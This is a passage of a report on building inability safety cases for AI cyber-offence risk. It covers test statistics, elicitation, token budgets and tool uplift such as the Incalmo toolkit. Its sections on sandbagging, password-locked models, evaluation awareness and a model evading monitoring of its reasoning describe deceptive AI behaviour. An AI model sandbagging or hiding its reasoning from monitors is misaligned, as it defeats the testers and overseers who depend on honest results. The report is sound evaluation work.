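|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Sixty failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of nearly 5%. At a 5% rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

The developer should therefore start from the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose an attacker can make *k* attempts, and the developer wants the chance of any success to stay below *q*. The number of failed runs needed for 95% confidence is:

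*n* = *k* × ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

| Attempts the attacker can make | Failed runs needed to keep the total chance below 50% | Failed runs needed to keep it below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 |
| 10 | 44 | 285 |
| 50 | 217 | 1,422 |

To keep the attacker's total chance of success below 10%, the developer needs about 28 failed test runs for every attempt the attacker can make. If even one test run succeeds, the developer needs many more.

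The budgets in the template give a rough idea of what this means in practice. The cheaper of the two models that solved the Zero Energy range cost $168 per run. At that price, an attacker with $1,000 could afford five attempts, and a developer would need 143 failed runs, which would cost about $24,000. This is affordable for a large company. A state with $1 million could afford nearly 6,000 attempts, and the developer would need about 170,000 failed runs at a cost of over $28 million. (A weaker model's runs might cost more or less, and attackers also have to pay for other things.)

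Developers are unlikely to run a long test 170,000 times, so ruling out help to rich attackers requires a different kind of evidence, such as the model's failure at much easier tasks that any successful attack would include. If a model can't complete the first few steps of a cyber range in any of several hundred short runs, that is better evidence than ten failures to complete the whole range.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts usually aren't. Suppose a model can always break into one company in 20 and never into the other 19. Attacking one randomly chosen company 50 times gives only a 5% chance of a break-in, because repeating the attempt doesn't change the result. Attacking 50 randomly chosen companies once each gives a 92% chance of at least one break-in. Repetition therefore helps most when attackers will accept any target. Similarly, a hundred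 runs on one task may show only that the model can't do that task, so testers should spread the runs over many tasks.

An attacker can also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. A test that restarts the model from scratch for each attempt would miss this.

### How far below the line

Most models solve some of the tasks in a suite, so the developer usually has to show that a score is below a threshold, not that it is zero. In the invented example, the model solved 8 of 40 discovery tasks, or 20%, while the average apprentice solved 35%. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of the flaws an attacker might look for, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on all such flaws runs from about 9% to 36%. That range includes 35%, so the model could be as good as the average apprentice and have scored lower only because of which tasks were sampled.

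A cautious developer would require the top of the model's range to fall below the bottom of the apprentices' range, which was about 8 tasks out of 40, or 20%. The model could then solve at most 2 of the 40 tasks. With 400 tasks, it could score 15% and still pass, because luck affects the score less in a larger suite. This standard is stricter than an ordinary statistical test of whether two averages differ, but other people bear the harm if a developer wrongly declares a model harmless.

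The margin also has to cover attackers who get more out of the model than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds for this reason but give no figure. If a better setup might double the score, a model that scores 15% in testing could reach 30% when an attacker uses it, and a margin that covers only sampling error would be far too small.

Developers who test models during training need a further margin to allow for improvement between tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A line 20 points above the August score would have given OpenAI very little warning. The company responded by planning as though each new model might reach the High risk level. This margin matters less for a released model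 with fixed weights, since its score can rise only if people find better ways to use it.

A model can stay below a well-chosen threshold, with a margin, and still enable serious harm. Experts in the pilot by Murray and colleagues estimated that the models of early 2025 raised a criminal group's chance of producing working malware from 25% to between 30% and 35%, which the researchers called a slight uplift. If groups reach that stage of an attack 1,000 times a year, this means 50 to 100 more successes at that stage. Yet it may count as no uplift under the template, because the groups need not have moved up a tier. A developer could show how much harm its threshold permits by publishing, next to the score, the number of extra successful attacks it would allow.

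## Elicitation: whether the test drew out the model's full ability

A model's score depends on both its ability and the testers' effort. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance by improving its prompts, tools and scaffold, giving it more compute, or fine-tuning it.

Goemans and colleagues' standard requires testers to match what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably do. Falling short is ordinary underelicitation, and it can make a capable model look unable. Testers who spend a month building a scaffold have probably done more than a data analyst with $1,000 would, but they have done less than a well-resourced state, which might train the model on secret data and have several experts supervise it as it works.

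Testers can fix ordinary underelicitation with more effort, but a sandbagging model, which underperforms deliberately, might fail every attempt however good its tools are. In that case, repeated failures would be no stronger evidence of inability than a single failure.

### When testers can stop

Goemans and colleagues base their stopping rule on elicitation guidelines from METR, a non-profit research group that measures AI abilities. Testers first work on a development set, which contains practice tasks separate from the final test. They repeatedly adjust the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. A spurious failure is caused by the setup rather than the model's limits, such as when a tool breaks or a correct answer is in the wrong format. Ideally, the testers also know of no other method that would predictably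 bring a large improvement.

The developer can support its claim that it met this standard by documenting the work and letting independent reviewers read the transcripts of individual runs. A score of zero looks the same whether the model could not find a solution or the scaffold crashed, but the transcripts usually show which happened. The developer can also watch public leaderboards for the results other people get with similar models, although some of them have reasons to keep their improvements secret.

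"Diminishing returns" is a weaker standard than it sounds. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model uses, so each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but takes ten times as many additional tokens. Returns per token diminish from the start, so testers could stop almost anywhere and truthfully claim to have met the standard. An inability case needs to meet a stricter one by showing that the score has stopped rising within the budget the attacker could afford.

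### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Prompts are the easiest thing to improve, and every attacker can rewrite them. If several people write their own instructions for the model and none of them raises its score on the practice tasks, the prompts are probably good enough. But better tools can still raise the score long after new prompts have stopped helping.

Anthropic describes an experiment in which tools greatly improved language models' attacks on simulated networks. Researchers tested six models on ten networks, with and without a toolkit called Incalmo. Without it, no model completed a multistage attack on any network, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 stole even one file. With it, models completed attacks on nine of the ten. The models are now old, and the researchers built some of the tools with these networks in mind, so an attacker would need others for real targets. Still, a developer who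 had seen only the results without Incalmo could have confidently claimed that the models lacked the ability, and the same models would have disproved the claim once given the toolkit.

To show that the tools are adequate, a developer could list the tools the attacker in the risk model would have and explain why any are missing from the test. Reviewers could then check the transcripts for runs that failed for lack of a tool.

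The scaffold determines whether a model can use a large budget, because a long attack produces far more text than a model can process at once. In AISI's tests, the scaffold replaced the older parts of a run with a summary, a technique called compaction, so that the model could continue. AISI could not say exactly how much of the resulting improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the models, but newer models gained more than older ones from the same type of scaffold.

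Even AISI's large tests explored few scaffolds. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used one simple design, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what better methods could achieve. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI also warned that it may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune its tests for them. This is a problem for inability arguments because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model if the estimate turns out to be too low. Similar scores from several teams that built their scaffolds separately would be better evidence.

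### Token budgets

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to keep budgets small. Models lost track of what they had done and could not recover from mistakes, so more tokens mostly meant higher costs. AISI and Irregular found this was changing with models released around November 2025. They gave models much larger budgets than usual, 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

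McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, later examined results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the limit. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The researchers measured this with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

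The result is how many percentage points ten times as many tokens would add if the improvement continued at the same rate. They counted a model as still improving if this result was at least one point. That threshold is easy to reach, because with 355 runs per model, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough. The finding therefore means that none of the ten models had clearly reached its limit, but not that all of them would have done much better with more tokens.

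A curve can also flatten for different reasons. The two models that stopped improving on The Last Ones were Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, and a version of Claude Mythos Preview, the newest. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 stopped because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps. Only Sonnet 4.5's curve could support an inability claim, and only for the scaffold they used.

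The token budget greatly affects AISI's best-known measure of progress, the time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI capped these tests at 2.5 million tokens per task. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* says the cap was meant to keep results comparable. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with the horizon doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91, according to The Decoder.

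These figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is partly an extrapolation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks despite the 2.5-million-token cap, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of about 2 hours at the same cap.

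A fixed token cap causes the most trouble on long tasks. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task rose roughly five to ten times when the time a person would need rose ten times. No model AISI tested could complete the cyber range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so none could have completed it under a cap of 2.5 million.

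More tokens do not help with every task. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from the usual 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Hacking offers many such checks, so a cyber test with a small token budget is particularly likely to understate a model's ability.

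Cost is a weak reason to set a small token budget for a single run. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens, its runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense comes from repeating such runs over many tasks.

AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high for very small budgets, because few runs succeed, and rises again for very large ones, because hopeless runs keep using tokens. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what an economical criminal would spend. It is less suitable for an inability claim because it is based on an average over many tasks. It may be too small to solve the hardest ones, and an attacker who needs to solve one of those would pay more.

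### Repeated attempts and human help

Many tests let a model submit only one answer. In AISI's cyber tests, models could keep trying and see whether they had succeeded. This is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing more submissions raised success rates by 6 to 17 percentage points on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

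An attacker can also start again. *AgentCyberRange* reports that results on its ranges varied a lot from run to run, so one or two failures there are weak evidence that a model can't succeed. But several short runs don't replace a long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long run with splitting it into ten shorter ones. On two software benchmarks and a mathematics benchmark, where models work with tools over many steps, splitting helped only when the total budget was close to the largest they tested. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and some of the newest did worse with it. The comparison did not include cyber tasks, but these also involve many steps, so testers should probably try both long runs and repeated ones.

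Human help is harder to measure. Help Net Security notes that AISI expected results on its Zero Energy range to improve with better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model. A hint can reveal why a weaker model fails. AISI acknowledged that it cannot tell from its ranges whether a model lacks hacking skill or just cannot keep to a plan through a long attack. Testers should therefore try giving the model a plan. Failure despite generous hints is much stronger evidence of inability than failure without help.

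### What $1,000 buys

In the template, lower-tier attackers have up to $1,000 per operation, which can be compared directly with test budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, $1,000 buys roughly 435 million tokens.

| Token budget | Approximate cost at the Zero Energy rate | How many fit into $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
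| 2.5 million (AISI's time-horizon cap) | $6 | 174 |
| 50 million (AISI's larger capture-the-flag budget) | $115 | 8.7 |
| 73.1 million (median Zero Energy run) | $168 | 6.0 |
| 100 million (The Last Ones) | $230 | 4.3 |

A developer who used the 2.5-million-token cap would give the model about $6 of computing to represent an attacker with $1,000. The attacker would have time to spend the full $1,000, because the 435 million tokens it buys would take about four days at the speed of the median run, and the template allows several weeks.

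The figure of 435 million depends on what kind of tokens the model uses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $0.40 for cached input (text the system has already processed) and $40 for output. An agent rereads much of its history at every step, so cached input can make up a large share of the total. For $1,000, an attacker could buy 2.5 billion tokens of cached input but only 25 million of output. A task that required more writing and less rereading would use up the money sooner. Costs also vary between runs on the same task. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

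AISI disabled the model's safeguards, so the comparison applies to an attacker who has bypassed them or has the weights of a similar model. The attacker would also have to spend some of the $1,000 on things other than tokens.

A developer can afford to match this budget. An attacker who spends it all on one long run makes only one attempt, so by the formula in the previous section, 29 failed runs of that length, costing about $29,000, would be enough to put the chance of success below 10%. A state with $1 million could use 435 billion tokens on one attempt. AISI mentions a software test by the research group Epoch in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens, so testers would need several hundred times as many to match the state's budget directly.

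### Fine-tuning and hidden ability

Fine-tuning can make a model better at hacking, and it can also expose a hidden ability. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) measures the improvement by comparing Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, with a version fine-tuned for security challenges. On NYU CTF Bench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, the original solved 2.0% in one attempt and the fine-tuned version solved 7.7%. With two attempts, they solved 3.0% and 9.6%. Fine-tuning helped much more than a second attempt did, although the model remained weak.

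A model may be sandbagging, meaning that it can already do the task but pretends it cannot. If so, training it on successful demonstrations should push it towards using its real ability. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could not avoid this without a sudden, significant jump in capability. Developers can look for such jumps by checking whether the model fits the trend of earlier models in its family.

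Goemans and colleagues cite a 2024 study of "password-locked" models by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. This is encouraging, but the researchers had hidden the ability themselves, so they knew what to look for and could provide good demonstrations. Testers of a new model don't know whether it has a hidden ability, and they may have no good demonstrations of the most advanced attacks.

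Fine-tuning can also fail to draw out an ability when the model is not deliberately underperforming. The model may be unable to copy the demonstrated method but able to solve the task in a way the testers did not think of. It may also learn the training examples without improving at new tasks. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore more convincing if the testers tried several kinds of training data and the training clearly improved related skills.

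A high score after training is ambiguous in a different way, because the training might have taught the model the ability instead of revealing it. Whether it did matters for studying sandbagging, but much less for an inability claim about an open-weight model, because an attacker could do the same training.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that can recognise a test could behave differently during it. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it. OpenAI's statement is about its evaluations in general, so it does not establish how often the model recognises a cyber test or what it then does.

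Capture-the-flag tasks should be fairly easy to recognise, because they ask the model to find a planted string that real systems rarely contain. Recognising the exercise would let a model sandbag, but it could also make the model try harder, or make it more willing to attack because nobody will be hurt. Awareness alone therefore doesn't show that sandbagging happens. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capability, so it was not claiming that they were unable to do harm. Any ability they hid would be in addition to what the tests found.

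The obvious way to check for sandbagging is to read the model's reasoning for signs that it is failing on purpose. This check may be getting less reliable. The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra calls that model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, it is less likely to deceive testers, but an inability case that relied on this would also depend on the model's trustworthiness.

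When a new model does worse than an older one on a task, the drop is a poor warning sign of sandbagging on its own, because such drops are common. AISI found them on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Testers can still use them to decide which transcripts to read first.

### Whether conservative thresholds are enough

Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds, which work only if the margin is at least as large as the gap between the testers' results and an attacker's. In the experiments described above, more effort often made a large difference to the results.

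| Change in the test | Result with less effort | Result with more effort |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, best models | Time horizon of about 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| The same change, one recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Adding the Incalmo toolkit | 0 of 10 networks | 9 of 10 networks |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B | 2.0% of tasks | 7.7% of tasks |
| A second attempt after fine-tuning | 7.7% of tasks | 9.6% of tasks |

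A margin that allowed for a doubled score would cover only the effect in the last row. These effects come from different models and tests, so multiplying them together would be invalid. The Incalmo result may overstate what a toolkit would add today, because current models can build some of their own tools. But the token results are recent and show a six- or sevenfold difference from a change that any attacker with a few hundred dollars could make.

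In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If success kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of tokens, it would reach about 47% at 435 million, the number of tokens that $1,000 buys. On that projection, a developer who set the threshold at 40% and tested with 2 million tokens would report a margin of 35 points, even though an attacker spending $1,000 would exceed the threshold. The rise might well stop before then, but the developer could find out only by running longer tests.

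A margin is especially hard to set when a model scores zero, as the models without Incalmo did, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. In such cases, as with rich attackers, the developer needs to show that the model fails at much easier tasks.

The right margin also varies between models. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a developer who measured the gap on last year's model would probably allow too little for this year's. It would be safer to run a sample of tasks on the new model with the strongest scaffold available and the attacker's full budget, and base the margin on the improvement over the standard test. If the model crosses the threshold on that sample, the inability argument fails, even if the model stayed below the threshold on the standard test.

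## After release: new tools, scaffolds and targets

Even testers who match an attacker's full budget use the tools, prices and target systems of one date, but the inability claim has to hold in any realistic setting for as long as people can use the model. What counts as realistic also changes. Goemans and colleagues include enhancements that are "practical and typical", and a tool that only a few researchers have when a developer releases a model may be typical a year later, so the claim can become false even if nobody changes the model.

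### What can change

| What changes | Example | Usual effect on the inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and scaffolds around the same weights | Someone publishes a better toolkit | Weakens it |
| The weights | An attacker fine-tunes the model, or the developer updates it | Weakens it, unless the developer removes a skill from a model that only it hosts |
| Other models used alongside it | A new model can do the step this one fails | Weakens it, though the older model may then matter less |
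| Targets and defences | Companies fix old flaws, or researchers publish new ones | Strengthens or weakens it |

New scaffolds, fine-tuned versions and partner models can make a model worse as well as better, but an attacker will go back to the old setup if a new one performs worse. The inability claim therefore depends on the best available combination, and that can only improve as people add options.

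The average effect of a scaffold can hide large effects on individual models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks of safe behaviour, with and without scaffolds. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts, made Claude Opus 4.6 about 17 points worse on a test of whether models flatter their users, and made Llama 4 about 19 points better. These benchmarks don't measure hacking ability, but if scaffolds affect it as unevenly, a developer can't infer from tests on other models that a new scaffold won't make its own model better at hacking.

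Attackers don't control a target's defences the way they control their own tools and scaffolds. When a company fixes its systems, the same model becomes less useful for attacking them, and the attacker can't undo this by going back to an earlier setup.

### The same model with better tools

Two experiments from 2025 measured how much an attacker could improve a model's performance after its release. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight coding model, without help from a stronger model or outside knowledge. The experiment was limited to eight GPU-hours, equivalent to running one high-end AI chip for eight hours, which cost less than $36.

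The test set was 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. The original agent solved 58% of them in a single attempt. The best of the five methods raised this to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, or about eight more tasks. That method let the model learn from its failures between attempts, and it worked better than just trying again.

Part of the gain comes from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. This is fair when an attacker can restart from the same position, such as when studying a copy of a program on their own computer, but not when each failure changes the target, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong guesses. Wei and colleagues found smaller gains when the agent had only one chance. A developer therefore has a stronger inability argument for attacks that allow no second attempt, although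 an attacker can still improve the agent on practice systems beforehand.

Tools had a much larger effect in a later version of the Incalmo experiment described in the previous section. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in two setups on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each. In one, the model wrote its own low-level commands, using a prompt prepared with an expert's help. In the other, it chose high-level tasks and conventional software carried them out.

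| | Own commands | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where the model captured at least one key asset | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Networks where it did so in all five attempts | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Attempts had a 75-minute limit, so the model without the toolkit might have done somewhat better with more time.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the toolkit to see which mattered. They tested ten models on ten of the networks with only 19 low-level actions, similar to those Incalmo uses internally, and no model succeeded on any network. With the high-level tasks restored, each model succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Testers who had provided only the low-level actions would have recorded a complete failure, even though the models had every action they needed.

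The toolkit also mattered more than model size. On a network based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo stole the contents of every database, while the larger Sonnet 4 without it stole one file. This is a problem for arguments that a new model is safe because it scores below an older one, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. Such an argument continues to hold only if later tools do not help the new model much more than the old one.

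A developer could fairly attribute some of the danger to the toolkit, because Incalmo's conventional software carried out the individual steps. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all the steps as well as plan them, it failed on all three networks tested. But the model's planning seems to have mattered too. Caldera, a program with over 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, largely failed on the ten networks where the researchers tried it, although the comparison is imperfect because Caldera and Incalmo contain different tools. An inability argument therefore has to cover anything an attacker can do with the model and the toolkit together but could not do with the toolkit alone.

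Neither experiment shows that the models could attack well-run companies. The Incalmo networks had no defenders and contained only publicly known types of vulnerability. The models are also old, and newer ones need less help. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones with only a simple scaffold. A toolkit like Incalmo might therefore add less to a current model. The closest work from 2026, by McFadyen and colleagues, did not test this, because it varied the token budget but kept the scaffold the same.

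Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code so that defenders could use it to find weaknesses in their own networks. Attackers can download it too, so a developer can no longer easily argue that a realistic setting excludes such a toolkit.

### New weights and partner models

An attacker who has the weights can change the model itself. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their model on just 33 of its own successful attempts, and it improved on tasks it had not seen. When they trained it for longer, its solutions became less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. An attacker could avoid this by keeping the version with less training.

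The developer has to decide which modifications its claim covers. Wei and colleagues point out that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered versions of a model fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing power. A developer can easily state such a limit in a safety case, but it has to be high enough to include cheap changes that work well, including those that cost as little as $36.

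Developers also change their own models. AISI got better results from Mythos Preview after receiving a newer version, and it warns that estimates of a model's abilities can change with later versions, even without a new release. A safety case should therefore name the exact version the developer tested. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), adds that companies often build products on models from other providers, who may update them without notice, so a company's safety case could cover a version its product no longer uses.

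A safety case also needs to define the system it covers, beyond naming the model. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and safeguards. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether adding a tool creates a new system that needs new tests.

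Partner models create a problem that no test of a single model can reveal. Suppose an attacker relies entirely on AI models for both steps of a two-step attack. The success rates in this example are invented.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Model B alone | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| A for step 1, B for step 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Each developer could truthfully report that its own model succeeds 3% of the time, but the models used together succeed 12 times as often. If A was released first, its safety case might have been correct until B was released.

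It is hard to say how much of the risk each model contributes, which is partly why Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments. A developer could address this by testing its model with the best partners available and leaving a margin for later ones. Testing the steps of an attack separately would also help, because a 60% score on one step is a warning even if the whole attack nearly always fails.

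If attackers can get a new model that does both steps well, they no longer need A. A's release then adds little harm, although the claim that A is unable to help may still be false. The developer should therefore argue from what else is available to attackers instead of continuing to claim inability.

### Targets and defences

A model that can only exploit known flaws becomes more useful to attackers whenever someone publishes a new one, until the affected companies install the fix. The 2017 Equifax attackers used a flaw that had been public for two months. The model doesn't need to have been trained on the new flaw if the attacker's tools can look it up. Incalmo's software, for instance, uses libraries of known exploits that people can add to.

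Defenders can make the same model less dangerous by installing fixes faster, blocking repeated attempts, and using AI to find flaws before attackers do. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in using recent models to find vulnerabilities. It also plans to add active defences to its tests, which would help measure how much protection those defences give.

Better defences strengthen an inability claim only for the targets that have them. If nine companies in ten improve their security, a claim about well-defended companies becomes stronger, but an attacker who will accept any target can attack the tenth. A developer that relies on better defences must show that they protect the weakest targets in its risk model. It must also consider whether the defences will last, because a company can switch off a security control or connect a neglected system to its network.

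### How long a result stays valid

Developers could try to use the speed of AI progress to estimate how long a result will last. AISI's cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, seems suited to this. To measure task length, AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at different dates.

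In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model changed the February figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then progressed faster than either trend, and a later estimate mentioned in the previous section put the doubling time at 67 to 91 days. If a doubling time stays constant, the growth after a given number of months is:

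growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time in months)

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 91 days | 4 times | 16 times |

These figures compare successive new models, so they don't show how one model's abilities grow after release. AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the trend is no reason to expect the same weights to reach 32 minutes five months later. AISI's tests also used a simple scaffold and a token cap, which exclude much of what could make an old model more capable. To measure how long a result stays valid, testers would have to retest the same model every few months with the best tools then available.

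The trend is more useful for deciding how long a developer can apply one model's result to its successors. According to *Lessons from External Review*, Google DeepMind reasons this way in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the critical level.

Suppose a developer's model has a horizon of one hour, and the developer considers four hours dangerous. The horizon would reach four hours after doubling twice, which would take 16 months if it doubled every 8 months, about 9 months at the February rate, and 6 months if it doubled every 91 days. With yearly tests, the developer would catch the change in time only at the slowest rate. Individual models can also jump ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did, so the horizon could reach four hours in less than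 6 months.

New models can make an old one more dangerous by working alongside it or writing better scaffolds for it. Wei and colleagues showed that a model could improve its own workflow, and a stronger model could probably improve that workflow further. But nobody can convert the doubling time of frontier capabilities into a rate at which old models become more dangerous in these ways.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case recommend that a developer state how long its safety case is valid, justify that period, and say what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They were particularly concerned because some of the abilities that would undermine an inability argument also make products more useful, so developers try to build them. The same problem applies to cyber risk, because customers want models that write and debug software well, and those skills overlap with hacking.

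### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor all use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). An inability claim does not depend on these measures, but for an open-weight model it has to hold for as long as attackers would find the model useful, whereas for a hosted model it only has to hold until the developer can next check and respond.

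That period could be short if better open models soon replace it. AISI found that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tests. The 4-month figure comes from isolated tasks, where GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

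The lag could also grow. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint British and American test, the newer Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks.

A developer shouldn't base its safety case on the expectation that someone else will soon publish a more dangerous model. Attackers may keep using an older model because it is cheap or because they have already built tools for it. Every open-weight developer could also use the same reasoning to excuse its own release.

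Low prices also weaken inability claims. AISI compared the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range across models, at their developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Cost per run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on the range, but an attacker with the template's $1,000 budget could run it 840 times. Actual costs may differ because AISI used other providers for the open models. If runs are independent, a developer would need about 24,000 failed runs, by the formula in the section on thresholds, to show that the attacker's total chance of success is below 10%. Because the template's budgets are in dollars, an attacker can make twice as many attempts if the price of a run halves after release, and the developer's original number of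 test runs is then no longer enough.

AISI notes that a provider can't change or discontinue an open-weight model that people run themselves. This gives open weights one advantage for testing, because researchers can test the same weights again years later with new tools. That may be impossible with a hosted model that its developer has updated or retired.

### Revising the safety case

In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer's procedure for revising the safety case supports only the claim about novel attacks. But a toolkit like Incalmo uses known vulnerabilities, so it would undermine the claim about conventional attacks, which is the actual inability argument. A developer should apply the procedure to both claims.

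Lee and colleagues later proposed making revision a routine part of the safety case, building on earlier "dynamic" safety cases, in which software links claims to current measurements. They reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. In their proposal, each safety case lists the events that require new validation. One tool would update the case after every design change or test, another would let government bodies or accredited reviewers check it, and a registry would keep the approved versions. Their worked example is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for offensive cyber risk.

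A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), recommends recording the evidence for each assumption in a risk model and the developer's confidence in it, so that the model's maintainers can see which assumptions to check when something changes. The report suggests four triggers for an update: the release of a significantly more capable model, a documented attack campaign of a new kind, new test results, and the failure of a core assumption. It criticises updating only on a fixed schedule, which can be too slow when conditions change quickly and wasteful when they don't.

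In a cyber inability case, the assumptions and triggers could look like this:

| Assumption | Event that should trigger a review | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have no better tools than the testers had | Someone publishes a toolkit that greatly improves a similar model | Repeat the tests with the toolkit |
| People are using the version that the developer tested | The developer updates the model, or a stronger fine-tuned version appears | Test the new version |
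| No available model supplies the missing skill | A new model passes the tasks that this one fails | Test the two together |
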